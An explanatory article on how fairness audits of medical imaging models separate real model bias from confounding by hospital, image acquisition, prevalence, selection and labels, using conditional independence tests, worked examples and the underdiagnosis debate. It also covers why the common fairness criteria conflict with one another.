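# Fairness audits of medical imaging models: demographic confounding and conditional independence tests

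## What a fairness audit of an imaging model tests

In a fairness audit of a medical imaging model, the auditor checks whether the model's predictions differ between groups of patients, such as women and men, or patients of different self-reported race, and tries to establish why. These models use X-rays, scans or skin photographs to estimate whether a disease is present. A difference between groups can come from the model, from how common the disease is in each group, from the hospital that took the images, or from chance. Most of the auditor's work is distinguishing between these causes.

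A recent example comes from Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*. One of their chest X-ray classifiers looked for pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Among radiographs without pneumothorax, it flagged 34 of every 100 from Asian patients and 11 of every 100 from Hispanic or Latino patients. (These patients were not necessarily healthy. They may have had other diseases, and a finding that nobody mentioned counted as absent.)

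The gap between Asian and Hispanic or Latino patients may reflect differences between hospitals rather than worse treatment of Asian patients by the classifier. The test set pooled two hospitals, and the two groups come mostly from different ones. All 552 Hispanic or Latino test patients are in MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from a Boston hospital, while 1,082 of the 1,407 Asian patients are in CheXpert, from Stanford. If the classifier flags more images at Stanford whoever the patient is, a gap like this one will appear. The auditor therefore has to test whether the flag still depends on race among comparable images from the same hospital.

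### From image to decision

The model starts from the image, *X*. A neural network called an encoder turns it into an embedding, *E*, which is a list of numbers: 512 for the encoder BiomedCLIP, 768 for RAD-DINO, the encoder behind the pneumothorax classifier. In an ordinary disease classifier, as Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, explain, the embedding is the network's second-to-last layer. The individual numbers have no meaning that a person could read off. A final prediction layer gives each of them a weight and adds them up, which yields the score, *S*:

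$$S = \sigma(w \cdot E + b)$$

Here *w* holds the weights, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The decision, *D*, is "yes" when the score reaches a threshold and "no" otherwise. Lotfinia and colleagues set each threshold so that the classifier correctly identified 80% of the positive images in a validation set, and applied the same threshold to every group.

Three more variables come from the records. The label, *Y*, is the recorded diagnosis the auditor uses to score the model, and it may be wrong. The attribute, *A*, is the demographic variable under audit. The measured confounders, *C*, are recorded factors that influence both variables in a comparison, such as hospital, scanner, or radiograph view (whether the beam entered from the front or the back). The classifier here takes none of the three as input, so any information about *A* in *D* must come from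 the image.

### Independence, overall and within strata

Two variables are independent if knowing one tells you nothing about the other. They are conditionally independent given a third if, once you know the third, the second adds nothing about the first. For generic variables *U*, *V* and *W*, "*U* is independent of *V* given *W*", written $U \perp V \mid W$, means that for all values *u*, *v* and *w* that can occur,

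$$P(U=u \mid V=v, W=w) = P(U=u \mid W=w)$$

Dropping *W* from both sides gives plain independence, $U \perp V$.

The two can differ completely. The counts below are invented, but the totals match the pneumothorax case. Every radiograph in the table lacks the finding.

| | Group 1: flagged / total | Group 2: flagged / total |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital P | 320 / 800 (40%) | 12 / 30 (40%) |
| Hospital Q | 20 / 200 (10%) | 87 / 870 (10%) |
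| Both hospitals | 340 / 1,000 (34%) | 99 / 900 (11%) |

Overall, the classifier flags group 1 three times as often as the other group. Within each hospital (stratum), it flags both groups at the same rate. Group membership predicts the flag only because it predicts the hospital. Among radiographs with *Y* = 0, the flag *D* depends on group *A* but is independent of *A* given hospital *C*.

Lotfinia and colleagues tested 117 chest X-ray models on real data and measured each model's gap in false positive rate between the race groups with the highest and lowest rates. The median gap was 21 per 100 radiographs with the hospitals pooled, 12 within MIMIC-CXR and 6 within CheXpert (which had three of the four race groups). Pooling the hospitals seems to have produced a substantial part of the gap, but a substantial part remained when each hospital was analyzed separately.

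Conditioning can also reveal a dependence rather than remove one. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes rankings that look fair on average even though people from the protected group consistently rank below others with identical relevant features.

### P-values, and the two ways to be wrong

Two samples of patients would give slightly different rates even if the true rates were identical. A hypothesis test compares the observed gap with the gaps that chance alone would produce. The null hypothesis is that there is no dependence. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below a level chosen beforehand, usually 0.05.

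Lotfinia and colleagues estimated how large a gap between groups chance alone would produce. They resampled their test patients at random 1,000 times, keeping each patient's images together. In each resample, they subtracted each group's rate in the full test set from its rate in the resample, which left only random variation. For the pneumothorax classifier, this variation produced an average gap of 2.6 per 100. The observed gap was 23.1 per 100, with a p-value of 0.001, about the lowest that 1,000 resamples can give.

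That result rejects the hypothesis that false positive rates are equal across race groups in the pooled data. Even a tiny p-value for that hypothesis is no evidence that the rates differ within a hospital.

A Type I error is the rejection of a true null hypothesis, which in a fairness audit means reporting a dependence that does not exist. A sound test at the 0.05 level makes this error about 5% of the time. An auditor can check this by shuffling the recorded race among patients, so that any remaining gap is due to chance, and rerunning the test. When Lotfinia and colleagues did this for gaps in false positive rates, a test that resampled whole patients rejected the null hypothesis in 5.2% of cases. A simpler version that treated every image as independent, although many patients contributed several similar ones, rejected it in 52%.

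Power is the probability that a test detects a dependence that exists. To measure it, the same paper added random noise to the scores of one shuffled group and compared the groups by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a random image with the finding scores higher than a random image without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With moderate noise, the median AUROC gap between groups was 0.042, and the test detected it 25% of the time. With twice the noise, the gap was 0.078, and the test detected it 64% of the time.

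Low power is why failing to reject does not show independence. The AUROC results for race in the undamaged data are a good illustration:

| Test patients | Median AUROC gap | Median gap expected by chance | Models with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals pooled | 0.059 | 0.035 | 40 of 117 |
| MIMIC-CXR only | 0.060 | 0.046 | 0 of 117 |
| CheXpert only | 0.034 | 0.033 | 0 of 117 |

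In CheXpert, the AUROC gap may have been a hospital effect that vanished under conditioning. In MIMIC-CXR, however, the median gap did not shrink. The gap expected by chance grew because there were fewer patients, and a typical model would have needed a gap of about 0.082 to count as significant even before correction for the number of models tested. Lotfinia and colleagues note that a non-significant difference "has not been shown to be absent".

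Showing that a dependence is absent takes a different procedure, an equivalence test. The auditor fixes in advance a margin below which a dependence is too small to matter, and claims equivalence only if the whole confidence interval (the range of values compatible with the data) lies within that margin. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) applied this test to a privacy question, whether patients whose demographics are easier to read from an embedding are also easier to identify as members of the training set. The margin was a partial correlation of 0.1 in either direction. On CheXpert, all 72 intervals fell within it, and none extended past 0.056. On a second dataset, NIH ChestX-ray14, 6 of 28 intervals did not fall within the margin, and the paper withdraws the claim of equivalence for those runs.

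### Predictable, encoded, used

Discussions of bias in imaging models often run together three findings that call for different evidence.

An attribute *A* is *predictable* if some model can recover it from the image *X*, so that *X* and *A* are dependent. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed this for race in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* by training networks to predict race from images. Predictability is a property of the images and does not depend on any diagnostic model.

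An attribute is *encoded* if the embedding of a particular model contains it, so that *E* and *A* are dependent. The usual check is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the attribute from the embedding alone. Askari and Golnari report these AUROCs for linear probes on CheXpert:

| Encoder | Age | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP (biomedical images and text) | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
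| DINOv2 (general images) | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| RAD-DINO (chest radiographs) | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as encoding an attribute if a probe predicts that attribute better than chance, and notes that encoding therefore depends partly on which patients are in the evaluation data. Encoding need not come from training on a diagnosis. DINOv2 is not a medical encoder, yet sex can be predicted almost perfectly from its output.

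A model *uses* an attribute if its prediction layer relies on the encoded information, so that the output depends on it. A model can encode an attribute without using it, because the formula for the score can give that information zero weight. Suppose an embedding had just two numbers, the first tracking fluid in the lungs and the second tracking sex, and the two were unrelated. A disease classifier with weights (1, 0) would ignore sex, even though a probe with weights (0, 1) could recover it perfectly from the same embedding. Real embeddings are far messier, but in a case like this it would be wrong to infer from the probe's success that the classifier uses sex.

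The embedding is a fixed function of the image, and the score is a fixed function of the embedding. If the image contains no information about *A*, then neither does *E*, and if *E* is independent of *A*, then so are *S* and *D*. But an image can contain information about *A* that the embedding does not encode, and the embedding can encode *A* without the score depending on it. An audit therefore needs separate evidence that the embedding encodes *A* and that the score depends on it.

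A plain dependence between score and attribute also does not show whether the model uses the attribute. If a disease is more common in older patients, a flawless classifier will give older patients higher scores on average. Conversely, Ferrara points out that a model may favour a group through one feature and penalise it through another, so that the two effects cancel in the overall rates.

There is some evidence that models that encode a demographic attribute more strongly also tend to be less fair. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained many chest X-ray models with different settings. They measured how well each model's features predicted an attribute and how unequal its error rates were. For age, in models that predict whether an X-ray is free of disease, the correlation between the two measures was 0.82. Yang and colleagues take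 this as a sign of demographic shortcuts, while granting that encoding alone does not imply a fairness violation. The correlation is suggestive, but another property of the training settings could be driving both.

### Group comparisons and conditional tests

Most audits are simpler than a conditional independence test. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (Ferrante and Echeveste, 2024) describes the standard routine as choosing a demographic attribute in advance and comparing performance between the groups it defines. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) lists the two most common measures as the difference in true positive rates and the difference in the share of patients whom the model calls positive. In a typical audit, *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised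 inference* (2025) compares a classifier's error rates for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) between women and men, with confidence intervals based on 500 labelled radiographs.

Comparing true or false positive rates across groups conditions on the label but on none of the variables in *C*. (The hypothesis that both rates are equal across groups is called equalised odds, $D \perp A \mid Y$.) Many audits also skip the hypothesis test. Ferrara criticises computing a single number and comparing it with a fixed cut-off, because this raises false alarms in small groups, where the number is mostly noise, and misses real disparities in large ones. A conditional test replaces the cut-off with a p-value and tests whether any dependence remains once the other variables are fixed.

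The choice can change the audit's result. Glocker and colleagues audited a model that predicts "no finding", so a false positive is a patient with disease whom the model calls clear, the reverse of the pneumothorax case. On MIMIC-CXR, the false positive rate was 25% for Black patients, against a target of 20% for everyone. They then resampled the test set so that the race groups matched in age and in how common disease was, and the rate fell to 21%. For pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, the same correction on CheXpert made very little difference. The share of cases detected rose from 71% to 72% in Black patients and from 77% to 78% in White patients.

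Holding more variables fixed reduces statistical power, because each stratum contains fewer patients. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared race groups within hospitals, an average AUROC gap of about 0.066 was large enough to distinguish from chance in a typical model. When they also held radiograph view and age band fixed, the gap had to reach 0.143.

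## How demographic attributes become tied to a model's predictions

A model that receives only an image can still produce different predictions for different groups, because the image carries traces of the patient's body, the disease and the machine. Few people were surprised that sex and age leave such traces, but radiologists do not expect to see race in an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya and colleagues measured how accurately neural networks recover race and showed clearly that they can. They also tried to find out what in the image the networks were relying on, but mostly ruled out possible explanations, at least one of which later work has reopened.

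### How accurately networks recover race

The team used nine datasets. Three were large chest X-ray collections (MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and one from Emory University in Atlanta), with about 209,000 patients in total. The other six held chest CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of the neck and hand. Patients reported their own race, which the team treated as a social rather than biological category. The team included Asian, Black and White patients. They excluded Hispanic patients, whom the datasets recorded inconsistently, and groups too small to analyse.

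The AUROCs for recognising race were:

| Images | Tested on the same dataset | Tested on a different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.97–0.99 | 0.91–0.98 |
| Chest CT, whole scan | 0.96 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Neck X-ray | 0.91 | |
| Hand X-ray (the paper gives two figures) | 0.87, 0.91 | |
| Mammogram, whole study | 0.81 | |

A network trained on Boston X-rays still recognised race in X-rays from Stanford and Atlanta, so a peculiarity of one hospital cannot be the whole explanation, though a practice shared by many hospitals could be. An earlier attempt by Jabbour and colleagues did much worse, with an AUC of only 0.66 on 1,296 chest X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that the training method explains the lower score, because Jabbour's team had trained most of the network on other hospitals' images and adjusted only the last layers.

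### The explanations they tested

The team had two ways to test a candidate explanation. If body build explained the result, body build alone should predict race well, and an image-based network should predict it much less accurately among patients of similar build. The table gives AUROCs for both tests where the team ran them.

| Candidate | Race predicted from the candidate alone | Race predicted from images, with the candidate fixed or removed |
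|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 | 0.92–0.99 |
| Breast density | 0.54 (0.61 with age added) | |
| Recorded diseases | 0.52–0.61 | 0.91–0.95 among images with no finding |
| Age, sex, disease and build together | 0.64–0.65 | |
| Bone density | | 0.94–0.96 |

None of the three factors, body mass index, recorded disease and bone density, comes close to explaining an AUROC of 0.98, but the tests don't fully rule out a contribution from any of them. Body mass index is a single number that doesn't reflect how fat and muscle are distributed. A list of recorded diseases doesn't show much about their severity. To remove bone density, the team capped the brightness of the brightest pixels, and they acknowledge that some bone may have stayed visible.

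When the team trained a network to predict race from MIMIC-CXR images selected so that disease was equally distributed across race groups, the AUROC was only 0.75. Disease may therefore contribute more to race prediction than the other tests suggest. The drop could also come from a smaller training set, since balancing a dataset usually means discarding images.

The networks could still recognise race in severely degraded images. The AUROC was above 0.95 at 160 × 160 pixels and better than chance even at 4 × 4. Adding noise reduced it to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring reduced it to between 0.64 and 0.72. When a filter removed the coarse structure and left only fine texture, the networks still recognised race in images that the team's radiologists could not identify as X-rays.

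The signal for race is also spread across the image. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) cut each X-ray into nine squares in *Reading Race*, the preprint of the same study. Blanking out any one square left the AUROC at 0.90 or 0.91. Training on one square alone gave 0.87 or 0.88 for the top row and 0.60 for the worst square, at the bottom centre. These results make it unlikely that the networks were relying on a marker in the corner, and they count against any single organ as the source. This pattern would be expected from something that affects every pixel, such as the way the hospital exposed and processed the image.

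### The case for acquisition

Gichoya and colleagues argued that differences in how patients were imaged did not explain why networks could recognise race. Networks still recognised it when all the images came from one machine or one hospital. The researchers also wrote that staff in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert imaged all patients in the same places with the same processes, "presumably independently of race". Later work has challenged that last assumption.

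Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested whether the signal for race lies in the grey levels rather than in the anatomy. They reduced each X-ray to a count of the pixels in each shade of grey, discarding all shapes. The counts still predicted race. Gichoya and colleagues had found no signal in average pixel brightness, so the information must lie in the spread of shades. Exposure settings and image-processing software change the counts, but so does the thickness of the patient's chest, so this result alone does not show whether the signal comes from the imaging process or the patient's body.

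Lotter (2024) found, in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, that the technical parameters used to record an x-ray affect how AI models recognize a patient's race. Correcting for these parameters also reduced the differences between groups in how often models missed disease. Citing that paper, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) describe technical recording parameters, including view position, as major contributors to race recognition in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*. They therefore exclude all side views from their own data.

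A 2026 study trained a disease classifier on frontal MIMIC-CXR images, one per patient, and then probed its embedding for race. The AUROC was 0.64, and 0.62 on CheXpert. Cropping the images to the lungs lowered the CheXpert figure a little further. Banerjee and colleagues used much the same procedure in 2021 and got between 0.80 and 0.86. The two studies differ in too many ways for a controlled comparison; for instance, the 2026 test set contains equal numbers of each disease for each race group. But the lower figure is what one would expect if X-ray view and disease mix had supplied part of the earlier signal.

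*RadDiff* (2026) concludes that non-biological confounders largely drive race prediction from chest X-rays. Its method describes in plain language how two sets of radiology images differ, and the experiment used 15,000 X-rays divided equally among White, Asian and Black patients. This evidence is too weak for the conclusion, because a description can identify a feature that accompanies race in the images but can't show that a network depends on it. Showing dependence requires changing the feature and checking whether the network then fails to recognize race. Image acquisition clearly contributes to race recognition, but how much recognition would remain without it is unknown.

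### Six routes, and which of them are confounding

A model's predictions can differ between groups because the model recognises the attribute, because the groups differ in disease, or because somebody recorded the groups differently. A diagram can show each route with arrows, where an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second. In the strict sense, a confounder is a common cause of the two variables being compared, with arrows running from it into both. A mediator lies on a chain of arrows between them, and adjusting for it removes part of the attribute's own effect.

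| Route | Arrows | Confounding in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | attribute → body → image | No |
| Prevalence | attribute → disease → image | No |
| Hospital and scanner | attribute ← hospital → image | Yes, if the hospital determines the patient mix |
| View and exposure | attribute → severity of illness → view → image, or attribute ← hospital → view → image | Only in the second form |
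| Selection | attribute → inclusion in the dataset ← disease | No, this is selection bias |
| Labels | attribute → label ← disease | No, this is measurement error |

Wherever a route reaches the image, it continues through the embedding to the score and the decision.

*No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) gives the clinical example of breast cancer, which looks different in men and women because their breast density differs. Anatomical differences like this make a patient's group recognisable and can also make the disease harder to see in one group. When they do, there is no reason to expect equal accuracy across groups, and a gap in accuracy is poor evidence that the model is biased.

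Jones and colleagues use Alzheimer's disease as their example for prevalence. The disease is more common in older people, and brain scans show signs of age. A model that estimates a higher probability of disease for an older brain is using age appropriately. They argue that forcing such a model to ignore age would make its predictions worse.

### Hospital, scanner and view

Hospitals differ in both their patients and their equipment, which ties demographic attributes to a model's predictions. Models readily detect the differences in equipment. *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, a 2023 review, describes models that seemed to detect pneumonia or COVID-19 but had learned which institution the image came from.

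The hospital is a common cause in the sense that choosing a record from one hospital rather than another changes both the odds that it belongs to an Asian patient and the scanner used. This is a claim about records, since no hospital changes anyone's race.

Suppose a model flags 20% of healthy patients at site 1 and 5% at site 2, whatever their group. Group 1 has 80% of its patients at site 1, and group 2 has 20% of its patients there. The overall false positive rates are

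$$\text{Group 1: } 0.8 \times 0.20 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.17$$

$$\text{Group 2: } 0.2 \times 0.20 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.08$$

The gap is 9 percentage points overall and, as with hospitals P and Q earlier, zero within each site. It is the product of two differences, one in where the groups go and one in how the sites perform:

$$(0.8 - 0.2) \times (0.20 - 0.05) = 0.09$$

If either difference were zero, the gap would disappear. A test that conditions on site would correctly find no gap, but group 1 still has more false alarms, 170 per 1,000 healthy patients against 80 in group 2, which lead to more follow-up scans and more worry. An auditor who stopped at the conditional result would miss the obvious repair, which is to bring site 1's false alarm rate down to 5%. This would prevent 120 false alarms per 1,000 healthy patients in group 1 and 30 in group 2.

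If insurance or neighbourhood steers group 1 towards site 1, the arithmetic is the same but the causal interpretation changes. The arrow then runs from group to site, so site is a mediator and the 9 points are an effect of group membership through site. The auditor cannot determine which explanation is true by testing the image data.

View raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Staff use portable X-rays, in which the beam usually enters from the front, for patients too ill to go to the X-ray room. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (June 2026) reports that 60.5% of the frontal images in MIMIC-CXR are of this kind, because the dataset leans towards intensive care and emergency admissions. If one group arrives at hospital sicker, view lies on the path from group to image. If one hospital uses portable machines more and also serves more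 of that group, view is part of the confounding by hospital. In practice, both are probably true.

### Selection and labels

An imaging dataset includes only patients who were imaged. Jones and colleagues use the example of a skin clinic that some racial groups can access more easily than others. To use invented numbers, suppose that in both groups, 10 of every 100 patients with a suspicious mole have cancer. In the group with easy access, all 100 patients come to the clinic. In the other group, all 10 patients with cancer eventually come, but only 30 of the 90 without cancer do. The clinic's records then show cancer in 10% of the first group and 25% of the second, and no one could tell from the records alone that the true rates are equal. A model trained on these records would learn to predict a higher risk for the second group, and it would overestimate that group's risk anywhere with equal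 access.

Label errors can also differ between groups. Most large chest X-ray datasets get their labels from software that reads the radiologist's report. Jones and colleagues imagine software that works better on English reports than on Spanish ones, so that patients at one location get less accurate labels. An image model trained on those labels can learn to recognise the location from traces its scanner leaves in the images, and to reproduce the labelling errors made there.

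Harmless and harmful versions of the same route from a demographic attribute to a prediction can look identical to an auditor. In Jones and colleagues' examples, the Alzheimer's data and the skin clinic data both show more disease in one group, and only outside knowledge reveals that one difference is real and the other comes from unequal access to care. The literature does not offer reliable base rates either. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review from October 2026, classified 38% of the bias instances it found as problems of data representation and 19% as problems of labelling, but it warns that these figures count what authors report, not how much each problem contributes to actual disparities.

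### The dispute over underdiagnosis

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, the NIH's ChestX-ray14 and a combination of the three with 707,626 images. They defined the underdiagnosis rate as the false positive rate for the label "no finding", which is the share of ill patients to whom the model assigns that label.

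On MIMIC-CXR, the only one of the three datasets with race and insurance data, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. Hispanic women, for instance, had a higher rate than White women. In the NIH data, the rate was instead highest among men and people over 80, but the over-80 group was tiny, and the NIH hospital admits only patients with illnesses its doctors are studying.

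The pattern of errors also suggests that poor performance alone doesn't explain the missed disease. A model that was simply worse at reading one group's X-rays should miss more disease and make more false diagnoses in that group. Instead, the groups with more missed disease had fewer false diagnoses, because the models were more likely to classify these patients as disease-free.

Two replies appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2022. *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen et al., 2022) makes the objection stated in its title. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022) argues that differences in age and disease between the groups would produce this pattern. Clear X-rays are more common in some groups than in others. In CheXpert, 7% of White women over 40 have the label "no finding",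 compared with 21% of Black women under 40.

A short calculation shows how that can matter. Suppose two X-rays, one from each of these groups, contain the same evidence about disease, and the evidence makes "no finding" five times as likely as it would otherwise be, in terms of odds. Multiplying the starting odds by five gives

$$0.07 \rightarrow \frac{0.07}{0.93} \times 5 = 0.38 \rightarrow 27\%$$

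$$0.21 \rightarrow \frac{0.21}{0.79} \times 5 = 1.33 \rightarrow 57\%$$

A model that can estimate the patient's age from the image and has learned these base rates will give the second X-ray a much higher score for being clear. With a 50% threshold for everyone, it labels only the second patient clear. Compared with the first group, it will then label a larger share of the second group's ill patients as clear and a smaller share of its clear patients as ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this pattern as a sign of selective underdiagnosis, but this pattern is not enough to distinguish between the two accounts.

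Bernhardt and colleagues say that resampling, reweighting or different thresholds can correct for differences in population and prevalence. But none of these will help if doctors have systematically missed disease in one group. The most effective remedy then is to relabel the images.

Their second objection is that the test data came from the same source as the training data and so had the same faults. Suppose two groups each have 100 ill patients, but doctors missed 20 of those in group 2 and recorded them as clear. A perfect model would call all 200 ill, and the audit would count 20 false diagnoses of disease in group 2. A model that had learned to copy the doctors would appear to make no errors. The measured gap can be trusted only if the test labels are sound, but they came from the same pool as the training labels, which were the suspected source of the model's bias. The "no finding"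 label is also noisy for all patients. Against radiologists' annotations, CheXpert's labelling software had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false labels, where 1 is perfect) of 0.76.

Bernhardt and colleagues do not claim that the models were fair. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already written in the original paper that their labels might contain the bias they were measuring. They had also considered separate thresholds for each group but saw serious flaws, because some groups are too small to set a threshold reliably and racial categories have no clear boundaries. Lee, who covered the exchange for *The Pathologist*, reports that their published reply accepted several of the points about prevalence, biased training data and automatic labels. They stood by their main finding that the datasets contain biases which developers must deal with before anyone uses such models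 on patients.

The two sides were to some extent answering different questions. Nobody disputed that the models labeled more ill patients as disease-free in some groups than in others, and missed disease harms a patient just as much if a prevalence shift caused the error. The replies undermined only the inference about what caused the gap.

Evidence since then has mostly favoured the replies on that point. When Glocker and colleagues resampled the test patients to match in age and disease, most of the excess for Black patients on MIMIC-CXR went away. Sutariya and Petersen conclude from that work that such disparities tend to disappear after controlling for age, sex and disease distribution. Given Lotter's result, acquisition should be controlled for too. Newer models still show raw gaps. In March 2025, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*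 reported underdiagnosis rates on MIMIC-CXR that differed by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Differences in disease probably matter most in comparisons between age groups, so that gap is hard to interpret without adjustment. Gaps between race groups are harder to attribute entirely to confounding. Among the 117 chest X-ray models that Lotfinia and colleagues tested, gaps in false positive rates between race groups shrank within a single hospital but did not vanish.

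## Choosing the hypothesis and the variables to condition on

In the underdiagnosis dispute, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues compared patients with the same recorded diagnosis, while their critics wanted the groups to match in age and disease mix as well. These comparisons test different hypotheses, and the same model can satisfy one and violate the other on the same patients, so an auditor has to choose between them before running any tests.

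Five hypotheses cover most audits of imaging models:

| Hypothesis | Usual name | Question |
|---|---|---|
| $S \perp A$ | Demographic parity | Do all groups get the same scores overall? |
| $S \perp A \mid Y$ | Equalised odds, for scores | Do patients with the same recorded diagnosis get the same scores, whatever their group? |
| $Y \perp A \mid S$ | Sufficiency, or equal meaning of a score | Does a given score go with the same risk of disease in every group? |
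| $S \perp A \mid Y, C$ | Conditional equalised odds | Do patients get the same scores if they also match on hospital, view and so on? |
| $E \perp A \mid C$ | None in common use | Does the embedding hold information about the attribute beyond what *C* accounts for? |

Equalised odds is stricter for scores than for decisions. If $S \perp A \mid Y$ holds, error rates are equal across groups at every threshold, whereas $D \perp A \mid Y$ requires this only at the threshold in use. In *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) regard equalised odds as a reasonable aim for decisions but doubt that it is one for scores.

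The last hypothesis, $E \perp A \mid C$, concerns what the model encodes. As in the unconditional case, it implies $S \perp A \mid C$ but is not implied by it. A good model will often violate the unconditional $E \perp A$, because accurate predictions differ between groups wherever prevalence does, as with breast cancer in women and men. Petersen and colleagues show by simulation that this effect grows with the number of diseases a model predicts. When prevalences differ between two groups, one can guess a patient's group from a long enough list of correct diagnoses, without any image.

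### One classifier, three answers

Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity (the share of ill patients it flags) of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups. The disease affects 30% of group 1 and 10% of group 2. With 1,000 patients in each group, the counts are:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 300 | 100 |
| Ill and flagged | 270 | 90 |
| Healthy and flagged | 70 | 90 |
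| All flagged | 340 (34%) | 180 (18%) |
| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 79% | 50% |

Demographic parity fails because the classifier flags 34% of group 1 and 18% of group 2. Equalised odds holds. The third hypothesis, here with the decision in place of the score, also fails, because the positive predictive value (PPV), the chance of disease given a positive result, is 79% in group 1 and 50% in group 2.

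How much the unequal PPV matters depends on what happens after a positive result. If every flagged patient has a biopsy, half of the biopsies in group 2 show no disease, compared with about one in five in group 1. If the hospital mainly uses the classifier to decide whom to send home, the share of ill patients the classifier misses matters more, and that share is the same in both groups.

Demographic parity is hard to defend for a diagnostic model. Petersen and colleagues cite Zhao and Gordon's theorem that, under parity, the error rates of two groups must add up to at least the difference in prevalence. In this example the sum is at least 20 percentage points, even for a model that could otherwise diagnose everyone correctly. Parity may make more sense when a hospital is allocating something scarce.

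### Why the hypotheses conflict

Better engineering could not make this classifier satisfy all three hypotheses. Even a perfect classifier would fail demographic parity, because it would flag 30% of group 1 and 10% of group 2. Equalised odds and equal meaning also conflict with each other in any imperfect classifier when prevalence differs. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a short proof. In a group of *n* patients with prevalence *p*, the classifier produces $n(1-p) \times \text{FPR}$ false positives and $np \times \text{sensitivity}$ true positives, where FPR is the false positive rate. The ratio of false to true positives is also $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$. Setting the two equal gives

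$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{sensitivity}$$

If sensitivity and PPV are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the false positive rates must differ. To give group 2 a PPV of 79% while keeping its sensitivity at 90%, the classifier would need a false positive rate of 2.6% there, compared with 10% in group 1. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) describes this compromise, which equalizes sensitivity and PPV but not false positive rates. Raising the threshold for group 2 would not achieve it, because that would also lower sensitivity.

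A classifier with no false positives can satisfy the equation even when prevalence differs, because its PPV is 100% in every group. But if it still misses 10% of ill patients, the risk of illness after a negative result differs between groups. In group 1, 30 of the 730 unflagged patients are ill (4.1%), against 10 of 910 in group 2 (1.1%). *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) proves that if this risk must also be equal, the criteria can be met together only with perfect prediction or equal prevalence. A model can still fail all of them when prevalence is equal.

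Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Suppose the scores are calibrated in each group, meaning that of the patients who score 0.3, 30% are ill. The average score in a group then equals its prevalence. Let *a* be the average score of ill patients and *b* that of healthy ones, and suppose both are the same in the two groups. Then, in each group,

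$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b = p, \quad \text{or} \quad p\,(1-a) = (1-p)\,b$$

The equation gives 1 − *a* as 2.33 times *b* when *p* is 0.3 and 9 times *b* when *p* is 0.1. Both can be true only if *b* = 0 and *a* = 1, which means the model scores every healthy patient 0 and every ill patient 1.

These proofs grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. ProPublica, a news organisation, had found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. The tool's developer replied that a high-risk rating meant the same chance of reoffending in both groups. In the data Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black and 39% of White defendants reoffended, so both findings could be correct, and error rates had to differ in some way between the groups at any threshold where the developer's claim held.

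### What to expect of an accurate model

Since no model can satisfy every hypothesis when prevalence differs, an auditor needs to know which ones a good model would violate anyway. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, worked this out for models that predict as well as their inputs allow. The cases closest to radiology are those in which the disease affects the image. For a model that receives only the image, the results are:

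| How the groups differ | Equalised odds, $S \perp A \mid Y$ | Equal meaning, $Y \perp A \mid S$ |
|---|---|---|
| Only in prevalence | Holds | Not guaranteed |
| Only in how ill or healthy patients look on the image | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| In both | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

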